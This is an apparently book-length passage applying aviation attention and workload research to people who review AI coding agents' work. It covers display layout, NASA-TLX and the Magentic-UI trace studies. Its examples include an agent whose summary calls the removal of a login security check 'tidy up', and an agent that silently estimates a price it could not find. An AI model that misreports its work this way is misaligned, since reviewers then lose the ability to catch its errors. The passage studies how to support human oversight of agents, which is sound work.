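Expectancy is the hardest input to set. The code pane shows something new with every change, which suggests high expectancy, but only 4 of the 200 changes contain a serious flaw. After reviewing fifty sound changes, the reviewer may expect to find nothing wrong in the code. Lowering the pane's expectancy to 0.33 cuts its predicted score to 0.47, less than half the score for the test results.

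Rare flaws can still justify close reading if they are serious. Some earlier models, which Wickens, Dixon and Chang review, multiply importance by expectancy instead of adding them. Suppose that a flaw takes ten hours to repair if it gets through. Since 2% of changes are flawed, it is worth spending up to 0.02 × 10 hours, or 12 minutes, reading each change closely, provided that close reading always finds the flaw. Our reviewer has 12 minutes for each change. A missing account lock could create far more than ten hours of work, so changes to the login code deserve more than an equal share of the reviewer's week.

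### From looking to noticing

N-SEEV extends SEEV to predict whether someone will notice a particular event. The software moves a simulated gaze around the cockpit according to SEEV, then makes the event appear. If the gaze doesn't land on the event within 7.5 seconds, the event counts as missed. Repeating this many times gives a predicted miss rate.

In the 2009 study that pooled pilots' miss rates, Wickens and colleagues compared those rates with the model's predictions for three pairs of conditions: events outside or inside the cockpit, first or later surprises, and flights with or without a highway-in-the-sky display. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each condition. The correlation between predicted and observed miss rates was .73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7.

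This is encouraging but weaker than it may sound. With only six points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in ten. The researchers also say their only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was that it fitted an earlier experiment and gave the best correlation with these same miss rates, so the test was not fully independent. They didn't test the effect of a HUD. The model also underestimated how much harder first surprises are to notice than later ones, the difference that matters most to our reviewer.

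SEEV does better at predicting where pilots look. Wickens and colleagues report that it accounted for more than 90% of the variance in how pilots of small aircraft divided their viewing time, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. (Variance here means the differences between one display area and another, so 100% would be a perfect match.)

Code review adds a problem that these tests don't cover. N-SEEV treats an event as noticed if the person looks at it in time, which is reasonable for a warning light. But a reviewer can look at the deleted lines without realising that they contained the account lock. For this kind of event, the model would probably predict too few misses even if it predicted eye movements perfectly.

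### Estimating how much two tasks interfere

SEEV doesn't cover how well a person can do two tasks at once. In 1973 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described attention as a single pool of mental effort that all tasks share, but noted that this didn't explain all interference between tasks. Wickens then compared more than 50 studies and found that two tasks interfered less when they used different mental processes. Sometimes people could do one task just as well when the other became harder.

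This work led to multiple-resource theory, which holds that tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resources. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), Wickens divides these resources along four dimensions:

- Stage: perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- Code: spatial tasks, such as judging a direction, use different resources from verbal ones.
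- Modality: seeing uses different resources from hearing.
- Visual channel: focal vision reads text and recognises objects, while ambient vision senses orientation and movement across the whole visual field.

Wickens wanted each dimension to match a known division in the brain and a choice designers make, such as whether to use text or speech. Other researchers have proposed different lists, including one with 17 resources.

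Wickens also gives a simple score for the interference between two tasks. Each task gets a demand of 0 if the person does it automatically, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, so the two demands add up to between 0 and 4. The analyst then adds one point for each dimension on which the tasks use the same resource, up to 4 points, for a final score between 0 and 8.

Suppose our reviewer reads a code change while following a text log of what the other two agents are doing. A designer is considering replacing the log with spoken alerts.

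| | Code and text log | Code and spoken alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of reading the code | 2 | 2 |
| Demand of the second task | 1 | 1 |
| Same stage (perceiving and thinking) | 1 | 1 |
| Same code (verbal) | 1 | 1 |
| Same modality | 1 | 0 |
| Same visual channel | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 |

Several of these scores are judgements. Code consists of words and symbols, but following its structure may be partly spatial, which would lower both totals. Spoken alerts may deserve a 2 for demand if the reviewer has to work out which agent each one concerns, which would shrink the advantage of speech to one point. The visual channel is a subdivision of vision, so switching from text to speech removes two points for what is arguably one difference. Counting them as one would give totals of 6 and 5.

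The comparison is also flawed because the two designs don't present the same information. A log shows everything, while alerts show only what the software selects. Some of the reduction in workload would therefore come from giving the reviewer less to check.

### Evidence for moving information to sound

Wickens, Dixon and Chang tested a similar idea with 24 pilots who each controlled one or two simulated drones. The pilots flew to a series of targets, watched images of the ground for other targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. Controlling a second drone worsened performance on all three tasks. Presenting some information by sound made performance drop less, as did automating the flight path. Sound worked especially well for announcing system failures, which pilots could often deal with alongside their other work.

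No single theory explained all the results. Some results fitted the theory that people do only one demanding task at a time, some fitted the theory that all tasks draw on a single pool of effort, and some fitted the theory that different kinds of task draw on separate pools. Our reviewer's case may be closest to the first, since no one can read a code change and a text log at the same time. If so, the score of 7 represents constant switching between the two.

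Sound can also hurt performance by pulling attention away from the main task, an effect called auditory preemption. Wickens, Dixon and Chang describe a 2001 study in which pilots watched for traffic less well and were less accurate at following their path and handling instructions when they heard the instructions than when they read them. But in *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, Wickens, Goh and colleagues found a modest advantage for sound among 12 pilots, because reading made them look down. Presenting the information both ways gave no benefit.

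Sound has the greatest advantage when it saves people from looking back and forth between displays that are far apart. Our reviewer's panes are all on one monitor, so spoken alerts would probably help less than the two-point difference suggests.

### What the interference score can predict

The score did well in a test with drivers. Horrey and Wickens had people drive in a simulator on three kinds of road, of increasing difficulty, while doing a second task. The information for that task came by sound, on a head-up display or on a head-down display, which made nine combinations of road and presentation method. Wickens reports that a slightly modified version of the score accounted for 98% of the variance in responses to unexpected hazards and 92% of the variance in performance on the second task.

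The model failed to predict how well drivers stayed in their lane. Wickens gives two reasons. That version didn't separate focal from ambient vision, and drivers can use ambient vision to stay in lane while looking down at a display. Drivers also treated staying in lane as their main task and kept doing it well at the expense of their other tasks.

A designer therefore can't tell from the total score which task will suffer, and has to work that out from what people are likely to prioritize. Our reviewer might keep reading the code carefully but stop following the log, or maintain the pace of work by reading the code less carefully. A visible queue of waiting changes would probably encourage faster, less careful reading.

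Wickens says the model is for comparing designs. A score of 5 is better than 7, but neither score is acceptable or unacceptable in itself. The model also matters only when the tasks together demand more than the person can give. If our reviewer has capacity to spare, changing the log to speech may not affect performance.

Workload is how much a task or set of tasks demands of a person's limited mental resources, and interference is how much one task worsens performance on another. A reviewer who works through a difficult code change while doing nothing else has a high workload but no interference. Splitting information between eyes and ears may reduce interference, but it won't make the code easier to understand.

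### The cost of switching between agents

The interference score leaves out the time it takes to switch between tasks. *Executive Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, traces the research to a 1927 experiment in which people worked through lists of numbers, either repeating the same operation or alternating between addition and subtraction. Alternating took much longer. A later experiment reduced the delay by printing "+3" or "–3" beside each number, so that people didn't have to remember which operation came next. The equivalent for our reviewer would be to label every pane with the agent's name and task.

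Pilots who supervised two simulated drones took more than a second longer each time they switched between subtasks. In a 12-minute review, resuming in the wrong place is a bigger danger than losing a second. *Executive Control* describes how pilots preparing for takeoff in Detroit in 1987 stopped to answer air traffic control, then resumed their checklist after the step for setting the wing flaps. The plane crashed, and more than 100 people died. A reviewer who leaves a change to help another agent could similarly resume below the deleted lines and miss them.

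People who have too much to do also tend to stick with their current task. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria estimated from 31 experiments that people stay with it about 60% of the time when they could switch. When choosing between other tasks, they picked the easier one 63% of the time. Our reviewer might therefore leave the most complicated changes until the end of the week, when there is the least time to read them.

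A task's importance seems to have surprisingly little effect on how much attention people give it. In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues had more than fifty people operate a simulated robotic arm while managing a spacecraft's air supply. A model using each task's interest, salience and difficulty accounted for 96% of the variance in where they directed their attention across eight conditions, and adding priority did not improve it.

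The experimenters had told everyone that the two tasks were equally important, so they could learn little about priority from that result. They also used the data to decide that difficulty should count as attracting attention, so the 96% is more a description of these results than a prediction. However, an earlier experiment with four tasks did find little effect of priority, so it would be unwise to assume that our reviewer will turn to a security change promptly just because company policy ranks it first.

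### Measuring workload with NASA-TLX

Once people can try a display, researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s. Its six scales are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026, *Synthetic TLX*). After finishing a task, people rate each scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, and higher ratings mean more workload.

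The original method weighted the scales before combining them. The weighting takes time and has no clear benefit, so most researchers now skip it and use the plain sum or average, known as the raw TLX. If our reviewer gave ratings of 70, 10, 60, 40, 65 and 55, the average would be 50.

Kuo and colleagues note that no universal threshold marks when workload exceeds a person's capacity. Because people also use workload scales differently, researchers often ask the same person to rate two or more designs. An average rating of 50 for one display is useful only when compared with another rating, such as an average of 40 for a different display.

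Some studies of AI tools use fixed bands anyway. *Prompt-with-Me* (2025), a study of a tool that helps programmers manage prompts, reports an average workload score of 21. It places that score in a "medium" band of 10 to 29, yet concludes that the tool imposed only a light load. The uncertainty range for the mental demand rating was about 15 to 45, which extends well above the band's upper limit. A comparison with the same work done without the tool would have been more informative.

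Kuo and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could predict the ratings before anyone tried a task. They had 162 people write emails, use a shopping website or solve a mystery with a chatbot. Each person did a basic version and two harder ones, one where the task itself was more complex and one where it was presented badly. AI agents then rated the same tasks.

The best forecasts came from agents that took on a human persona and carried out the task. Their ratings correlated with people's ratings at .834 for the chatbot task. This figure compares group averages across all six scales, so part of the agreement could come from simple patterns, such as low physical demand in desk work.

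Both people and agents rated the harder versions as more work than the basic one. But for the emails and the website, they disagreed about which of the two harder versions was more work, with all four prompting methods. A designer could use these forecasts to find a layout that adds a lot of work, but shouldn't rely on them to choose between two reasonable layouts.

People rated the badly presented chatbot task as significantly more work than the basic version. In the badly presented version, the chatbot restated each request, added a summary that only repeated the file and kept offering a next step. A coding agent that pads its summaries in the same way would add to our reviewer's workload without helping them find flaws.

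### Workload among people who supervise AI

Recent surveys suggest that AI can reduce total work while making the remaining work more intense. In the survey of 203 developers, 83% said agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both.

Three activities were the most demanding:

| Activity | Developers who rated it very or extremely demanding |
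|---|---|
| Reviewing and making sense of code that wasn't their own | 59% |
| Keeping up with changes in several files, sessions or agents | 58% |
| Not being sure that the output was right and nothing was missing | 57% |

These answers partly fit the pilot research. Tracking several agents resembles supervising several drones, and both are hard. But the other two activities involve understanding and judging the work, which neither SEEV nor the interference score measures well. The survey used its own questions instead of NASA-TLX, and its respondents were not a representative sample, so the percentages are more useful as a guide to what developers find hard than as an estimate for the whole profession.

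A survey of 1,488 US workers by the consultancy BCG is consistent with this. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or monitoring AI too much. According to Fortune (2026), workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. The survey can't show that oversight caused these differences, since people with demanding jobs may also have more AI output to check.

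The Decoder reports that workers in the same survey felt most productive with three AI tools at once and less productive with more than four. The survey asked about tools, which need not be agents working in parallel, and about how productive people felt, so the result doesn't show that three is the right number of coding agents for one person.

Two small experiments measured the effect of particular tools. In *AgentStepper* (2026), developers looked for faults in AI agents with or without an interactive debugger, and those with the debugger reported lower workload on all three tasks. This gives some support to Litt's preference for tools that let people inspect the work themselves. The researchers dropped the physical demand scale from the workload questionnaire, so their totals cannot be compared with totals from the full version.

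*Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) tested a system that helps people write better prompts, and recorded the brain activity of four participants. With the system, their estimated mental load fell least, by 7%, when they were checking the output. Four people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result makes sense because even with a better prompt, people still have to compare the answer with what they wanted.

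NASA-TLX may also miss the most useful detail about supervising several agents, because none of its scales measures switching between them. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of developers running coding agents in parallel, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether keeping track of every agent took a lot of mental effort, whether switching between agents disrupted their focus, and whether they felt they were constantly switching instead of making progress. A team could give our reviewer these questions alongside NASA-TLX after a session with each display.

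A reviewer who approved every change without reading it would probably rate the mental demand as very low. So if a new display lowers the ratings, the team still needs to check the miss rate to find out whether the display made the review easier or just led the reviewer to do less of it.

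## Placing AI output over the work or beside it

A designer can put an AI's account of its work inside the work, in a panel beside it, or on a separate page. Laying information over a scene makes the scene harder to see and the information harder to read (the clutter cost). If the information is somewhere else, people have to move their eyes or open another page to reach it, and they can miss something in the meantime (the scanning cost).

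Moving information closer to the work reduces how much a person has to scan, but it also adds clutter. Which effect matters more depends mostly on what the person has to do with the information.

### Measuring both costs in flight

In *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays*, Wickens and Ververs (1998) studied cruise flight, when pilots have to read their instruments and also look out for other aircraft. In the first of two experiments, 20 pilots flew a simple simulation on a single monitor. They followed commands, shown beside the instruments, to change heading, airspeed or altitude, and pressed a button when another aircraft appeared ahead. The instruments were either over the outside scene or lower down on a black background.

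Pilots noticed other aircraft sooner when the instruments were over the scene, taking 2.90 seconds on average instead of 3.50. But they responded more slowly to the commands and flew less accurately.

Poor contrast probably caused most of that loss. The symbols were at least 80 times as bright as the black background, but their brightness differed from that of the scene by a factor of 1.6 at most. So the experiment compared a clear display with a faint one, and symbols that faint also added little clutter.

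Wickens and Ververs fixed this in the second experiment. They gave both displays a contrast of about two to one and used a more realistic simulator, with 24 pilots. The HUD symbols and the outside scene were about three metres away, and the head-down display was on a monitor 65 centimetres away. Some versions of the display had only the instruments pilots needed, while others added plausible but irrelevant items, such as the time, wind and engine speed.

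With the HUD, pilots now responded 0.71 seconds sooner to commands and 0.66 seconds sooner to other aircraft. They flew equally accurately with either display. The benefit of scanning less outweighed the clutter of having symbols in the way.

The irrelevant items slowed pilots' responses to both kinds of event, whether the items appeared on the HUD or the head-down display. A designer therefore can't eliminate the delay by moving unnecessary information to a side panel.

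Wickens and Ververs also tried dimming the irrelevant items. This helped pilots notice other aircraft, and the remaining delay, compared with a display without those items, was too small to be statistically reliable. Dimming helped less with the commands, which pilots still noticed more slowly than when the irrelevant items were absent. People can look past dimmed items more easily, but they still have to sort through them when searching the display itself.

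A recent boating experiment fits this pattern. In *Effects of Environmental Clutter, Head-Mounted Display Clutter, and Head-Mounted Display Transparency*, Cardenas, Kandoi and colleagues (2026) had 30 people steer a speedboat around islands and floating obstacles in a virtual environment. They came closer to hazards only when the display was both crowded and opaque. But Cardenas (2026) explains in *Effects of Head Mounted Display Clutter, Transparency, and Optical Distance* that transparency makes symbols fainter and so harder to read, especially against a busy scene.

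The 1998 results are consistent with the runway studies, in which pilots with a HUD were slower to see a jet in their way, because the pilots in cruise flight were expecting other aircraft, which appeared four times in every block of trials. Their head-down display also made them refocus from three metres to 65 centimetres, so some of the HUD's advantage may have come from avoiding this refocusing. Our reviewer would not get this part of the benefit, because the reviewer's panes are all on one monitor.

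### Tasks that need one source and tasks that need both

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits of Overlay*, combined 82 effect sizes from 17 studies that compared overlaid and separate displays. When a task required people to integrate two sources, such as matching a peak on a map to a mountain in view, they were faster with overlaid displays and no less accurate. But they were more accurate with separate displays when they had to focus on one source and ignore the other.

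Two years later, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays*, looked more closely at tasks that need only one source. They tested 54 students and analysed the results of 49. A headset displayed a landscape photograph and a simple map, with the map either floating about 30 centimetres in front of the photograph or beside it. Each question required only the landscape, such as whether it contained an enemy tank, or only the map, such as whether one mountain was higher than another.

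| Measure | Effect of laying the map over the landscape |
|---|---|
| Errors in searching the landscape | More errors (d = 0.50) |
| Errors in reading the map | Fewer errors (d = 0.38) |
| Average time to answer | 7.90 seconds, up from 7.45 |

The d values give the size of each difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The overlay helped people with the map at the expense of the scene. The two effects on errors cancelled out, so a designer who looked only at total errors would have concluded that the position didn't matter. For an overseer, the same trade-off would mean understanding the AI's account better and the work itself worse.

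Adding detail to either image made people slower and less accurate. A crowded map may also have slowed the landscape search more than it slowed map reading, but this result depended on how the researchers transformed the response times.

With the headset, people were still almost half a second slower and made more search errors when the map was overlaid on the landscape. Warden and colleagues' claim that the headset eliminated the disadvantage of overlay is therefore too strong. Comparison with their earlier desktop experiment suggests that the headset reduced the disadvantage, probably because the map and the landscape were at different depths.

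An ordinary monitor has no such depth. In *Quantitative effects of overlay clutter and information access effort* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about terrain and a schematic map that were overlaid, adjacent or further apart. Clutter hurt performance more than separation did, particularly when a question concerned only one of the two. *Effects of Color Commonality of Overlay Clutter and Information Access Effort*, a similar experiment with maps, found no loss of performance when the displays were moved further apart.

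These results look less favourable to overlays than those of the 1998 flight experiment, but the tasks were different. The pilots had to keep watching both the instruments and the sky, and their head-down display was far from the outside view. The students needed only one image at a time, and the two images were side by side. Our reviewer's screen is more like the students' display, so scanning probably takes little effort and the case for overlaying information is weaker.

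### The proximity compatibility principle

The proximity compatibility principle is a design rule for this choice. According to the review *Proximity compatibility principle*, displays that people use for the same task or mental operation should be close together "in perceptual space". An earlier report, *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (1989), credits the principle to Wickens (1987) and applies it to tasks in which people must combine several pieces of information.

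How close two items seem depends on more than the distance between them. Items on opposite sides of a screen can seem close if they share a colour that nothing else has. A designer can therefore link a claim in a side panel to a line of code by giving both the same colour, without putting the claim on top of the code.

To apply the principle, the designer has to know what the reviewer is trying to do. Suppose an agent's summary includes the claim "renamed the timeout setting". To check it, the reviewer has to compare the claim with particular lines of code, so the claim and those lines should be close together. To find out whether the agent did anything it didn't mention, the reviewer has to read the code independently of the summary, and displaying the claim nearby only adds clutter.

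### Attaching information to the scene

A HUD symbol can be close to an object in a stronger sense if it appears to be part of the scene. Foyle, McCann and Shelden (1995), in *Attentional Issues with Superimposed Symbology*, describe three forms of scene-linked symbology:

- an outline over a real object, such as the edges of a runway
- a virtual object, such as a traffic light where a taxiway crosses a runway
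- an instrument reading on a virtual billboard that seems to stand beside the runway.

They tested the billboard idea with 14 men. The task was again to follow a ground path while holding an altitude. Some flights had an altitude gauge that stayed in one place on the screen, some had gauges that stood on the ground along the path and grew larger as the aircraft approached, and some had no gauge.

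Both kinds of gauge helped participants hold their altitude, and by about the same amount. The fixed gauge seemed to make them follow the path less closely, but this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). They followed the path more closely with the scene-linked gauges than with no gauge (p = .035). The gauge's format, number or dial, made no difference.

Foyle and colleagues attribute this to the scene-linked gauges moving with the world, which gave people less reason to see them as a separate object. But these gauges also stood on the path, so anyone reading one was already looking at the path. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

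The gauges might also have helped simply by marking the path more clearly. Shelden, Foyle and McCann (1997) tested this in *Effects of Scene-Linked Symbology on Flight Performance* with 30 men and three kinds of gauge, each placed on the path. One kind was frozen, one showed a compass heading of little use for the task, and one showed the altitude. Only the altitude gauges improved path following, so information attached to the scene helped when people had a reason to read it.

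In the 2001 experiment by Foyle and colleagues, moving the readout at least 7.7 degrees away from the path also eliminated the harm to path following. That is about 9 centimetres on a monitor 65 centimetres from the eyes. Participants followed the path better with the readout in the upper corner of the screen than with no readout. Information seems to do the most harm when it is placed over the work but not connected to it.

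The meta-analysis by Fadden and colleagues also found an advantage for conformal symbols over other HUD symbols. The gauge experiments, however, measured how well people did two assigned tasks and included no unexpected events that participants could miss.

### The tunnel in the sky

The highway in the sky, also called the tunnel in the sky, led pilots to miss hazards outside when it was displayed on an instrument panel. It also shows the limits of attaching information to a scene. On a HUD, the tunnel can line up with the real world, which should have made it safer if alignment prevented attentional tunnelling.

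Funabiki, Iijima and Tsuda (2009), in *Comparing Tunnel-In-The-Sky Display on HDD and HUD*, tested a tunnel-in-the-sky display with six pilots in a simulator at Japan's space agency. The pilots followed a curved route, watched for other aircraft, and pressed a switch when a small pink marker appeared at the edge of the front window. They flew with the tunnel on a normal instrument panel, on a panel with an enlarged image, on a HUD aligned with the scene, and on a HUD with a smaller, unaligned image.

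Pilots followed the route more accurately with the aligned HUD than with the normal panel, but they took longer to notice other aircraft and missed more of the markers. The HUD symbols can't have hidden the markers, because the markers appeared outside the area the symbols occupied.

The enlarged panel had similar effects on route following and noticing aircraft, so the head-up position wasn't the whole cause either. Both displays covered only 36 degrees of the view ahead, compared with 70 degrees for the normal panel. Funabiki and colleagues think that pilots who could see most of the tunnel were content to stay roughly inside it. With a narrower, magnified view, they had to steer by a precise marker in the centre, which took more of their attention.

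This study is small, and its results differ in several ways from earlier ones. One of the pilots, who had flown a real aircraft with a similar helmet display, said that spotting traffic was much easier in the aircraft than in the simulator. Still, the result fits the gauge experiments, in which gauges placed on the path improved path following. The tunnel was aligned with the route and improved route following, but the other aircraft weren't part of the tunnel.

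The same could happen in code review. Attaching an agent's notes to the lines they describe would probably help the reviewer check those lines. It would not help the reviewer notice a deletion that has no note, and might draw attention away from it.

### Three places for an AI's account

AI tools generally use one of three arrangements, or a mixture. Each has an approximate counterpart in the research on displays.

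The first puts notes inside the document or code change. These resemble scene-linked symbols, because each note stays with the passage it describes as the reader scrolls. A HUD symbol can cover an aircraft, but a note pushes lines apart instead of covering them, and it gives the reader more to read. For example, a function that once fitted on one screen may take up two, so the reviewer can't see its start and end together.

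A side panel leaves the work intact, but the reader has to match each item in the panel to the right passage. Links reduce the scanning this requires. A panel that scrolls with the work does too, as long as it shows only the items for the lines in view.

The third arrangement shows a summary in place of the work, which the reader has to open separately. This removes the clutter but maximizes the effort of scanning between the two. It is like flying on instruments alone, which is safe only if the instruments include everything that matters. An agent's summary may omit something that matters, as the flawed login change shows.

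The choice isn't permanent, because software can show and hide information far more easily than a cockpit can. A reviewer could read a risky change with the agent's notes hidden, then turn them on to check its claims. This sequence follows from the evidence on focused and integrated tasks, but none of the pilot or driver studies described here tested it.

### What people missed in agents' traces

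The most direct evidence from AI oversight comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent uses a web browser and runs code on someone's behalf. The agent produces a trace, a record of its plan, actions and reasons, with screenshots and summaries. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

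In the first study, participants used the unmodified system to run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing a website's tuna appetizers, and calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 appetizer lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

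The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log (the near domain), which listed three items added to the cart. The browser (the far domain) showed only two.

Most participants found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Several looked mainly at the final answer, and some checked further only if the answer seemed wrong. This happened even though the system provided all three placements, with a detailed trace, summaries and a live view of the browser.

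The second study tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" version explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A "specification" version listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, along with the assumptions the agent had made. With each display, participants judged three finished answers, two wrong and one right, and could always open the full trace.

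| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 525 seconds |

These percentages come from about two dozen judgements per display, and each display had its own tasks, so easier tasks could account for some of the difference. Participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The flowchart showed people the plan clearly but made it hard to see how the agent had carried it out.

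Another participant objected that citations lead people to check an answer along the agent's own route: "We can only validate by the path they go through". The tunnel has a similar problem, because marking a route well makes it easier to follow but also makes it harder to think of looking elsewhere.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with one close to the original. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

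| Measure | Original interface | New interface | Effect size (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | –0.65 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples. The new interface helped people find errors faster, but it hardly changed how often they were right. With so few participants, all three estimates are uncertain, and the range for time includes zero.

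The reported averages also imply that people in this sample missed as many errors with the new interface as with the original, accepting 11 of the 24 wrong answers (46%) with each. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, of which people wrongly rejected two with the original interface and none with the new one.

The change in confidence may be the more serious problem. With the original interface, people were more confident when they accepted a right answer (5.05) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.64). With the new interface, the two figures were almost the same (4.71 and 4.82), so a person's doubts were no longer a useful sign that an answer needed another look.

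The ticks could be responsible. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that seeing the green ticks together may have raised confidence. But the new interface also added links, highlighting and a summary, and we can't tell from the study which of these changes made the difference. Participants could look up the answers themselves, so they may have checked more thoroughly with both interfaces than they would at work.

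As in the pilot research, putting information close to the evidence made people faster. But the pilots only had to see an aircraft to respond to it, while people checking answers could look straight at an estimated price and still accept it. Better placement can help people find the passage with the error, but they need something other than the agent's account to recognize the error.

### Choosing a layout for the reviewer

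A team can choose a position for each item on the screen in four steps.

1. Write down the question that the item helps the overseer answer.
2. Decide whether answering it takes the item alone, the work alone, or a comparison of the two.
3. Put items for comparison next to the passage they concern, or link them to it. Keep everything else out of the work.
4. Remove items that answer no question. Dim or fold away those that the overseer needs only occasionally.

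For our reviewer, the result might look like this.

| Item | Question | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Did the agent do all of the task, and nothing more? | Beside the code, always visible |
| Agent's summary | Is each claim true? | Split into claims, each linked to its lines, and hidden during the first reading |
| Test results | Did any test check these lines? | Beside the lines, with the full results on another page |
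| Activity log | Did the agent run a dangerous command? | On its own page |
| Risk score | How much time does this change deserve? | In the queue, before the reviewer opens the change |

The request stays visible because the reviewer needs it for comparison and the agent didn't write it. The activity log has its own page because looking for a dangerous command requires only one source. The reviewer could still skip the log there, so opening it needs to be a fixed part of each review. Marks that point to particular lines raise further problems, because a wrong mark can send the reviewer to the wrong place.

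With this layout, the reviewer would first read the login change next to the request, with the agent's notes hidden, so no note would suggest that the deleted lines were harmless. The reviewer would then turn on the notes and find "tidy up the login code" attached to the removal of a security check, a mismatch that is easier to see there than on a summary page. Test results beside the same lines would show that no test had ever run them. These results come from the testing software, so they don't depend on the agent's description of its own work.

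This gives the reviewer two chances to notice the account lock and one piece of independent evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that they would recognise the lock.

The team can also estimate whether a faster layout is worth a higher miss rate. Suppose each summary contains ten claims, and finding the lines for a claim takes five seconds from a separate page but one second with a linked note. For 200 changes a week, the notes would save 10 × 4 × 200 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

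With four flawed changes a week, and the ten hours of repair per missed flaw assumed earlier, each percentage-point increase in the miss rate adds 0.01 × 4 × 10 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, of repair a week. If the notes raised the miss rate by six points, they would add more time than they saved.

The reviewer couldn't detect a six-point rise from ordinary work with only four flaws a week. Feeling more confident with the new layout wouldn't show whether it helped either, since the people who checked Magentic-UI's answers became more confident but missed just as many errors. To compare two layouts, the team would have to plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewer catches with each.

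## Highlighting items and showing confidence

Even with a good layout, the reviewer has to decide which of the 200 changes, and which lines in them, need a closer look. AI tools often try to help by drawing a box around part of an image, highlighting a line, or adding a score or a hedge such as "I'm not sure". A mark that directs attention to a place or item is called a cue. People usually find a flaw faster when a cue points to it. But they may look less carefully at everything else, and no software marks every flaw.

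### Expected and unexpected targets

In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft while searching the terrain for camouflaged targets. The display cued some targets, and the cues were either always right or right 75% of the time. The cues helped participants detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones.

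The less reliable cues helped people less, but people also tunnelled less with them. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, reports that when cues were only partly reliable, people noticed more of the unexpected targets that appeared together with a cued object. Presumably, they kept looking after finding the cued object.

Improving a cue may therefore also increase the neglect it causes. A highlighter that is right 99% of the time might lead our reviewer to skip more of the unmarked code than a mediocre one. The experiment was small and compared only two levels of reliability, so it doesn't show how far neglect keeps increasing as cues become more reliable.

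People also relied more on reliable cues when the terrain images were more realistic. Yeh attributes the effects of realism to targets being harder to see in realistic scenes, not to greater trust in the display. If the same is true of code, our reviewer would depend on highlights most in complicated changes, where the highlights are hardest to check.

A cue can also be imprecise, giving only a rough position. In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) had people search for hidden targets while monitoring other information on a helmet-mounted or handheld display. When the display showed little else, people did better on cued targets with the helmet display, whether or not the cues were precise. The helmet display gave no benefit for uncued targets. When it also showed irrelevant information, people detected targets less well than with the handheld display.

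### A convincing cue that is wrong

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, tested what people do when a cue is wrong. They placed 48 objects made of coloured toy blocks around a room. On each trial, participants studied a picture of one object for five seconds, then looked for it while wearing a see-through headset. The headset gave no help on some trials, and on others it showed an arrow pointing to the object, a small map marking its position, or an icon that kept its picture in view.

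The cues were always correct for half of the 56 participants. They were wrong on 17% of trials for the other half, who had been told that the cues might not be reliable. On those trials the object was missing and the arrow or map led to a look-alike, so the right response was to report that the object wasn't there.

A standard model of visual search explains why an arrow helps so much. Without a cue, the average search takes:

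`search time = a + nT/2`

Here n is the number of objects, T is the time to inspect one of them, and a is the time to confirm the choice and respond. The formula divides by two because people find the target, on average, after checking half of the objects. A correct arrow reduces the search time to a + T. Warden and colleagues estimated T at about 0.4 seconds, so the arrow replaces roughly 24 inspections, or 9.6 seconds, with one. But a person might have noticed something else during the skipped inspections.

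Participants chose correctly on 65% of trials without a cue and on 89% with a correct arrow. When the arrow was wrong, they were right only 13% of the time. The icon produced a smaller drop, from 80% to 43%. (The paper also gives 57% for the wrong icon, but the error rate it reports elsewhere fits 43% better.)

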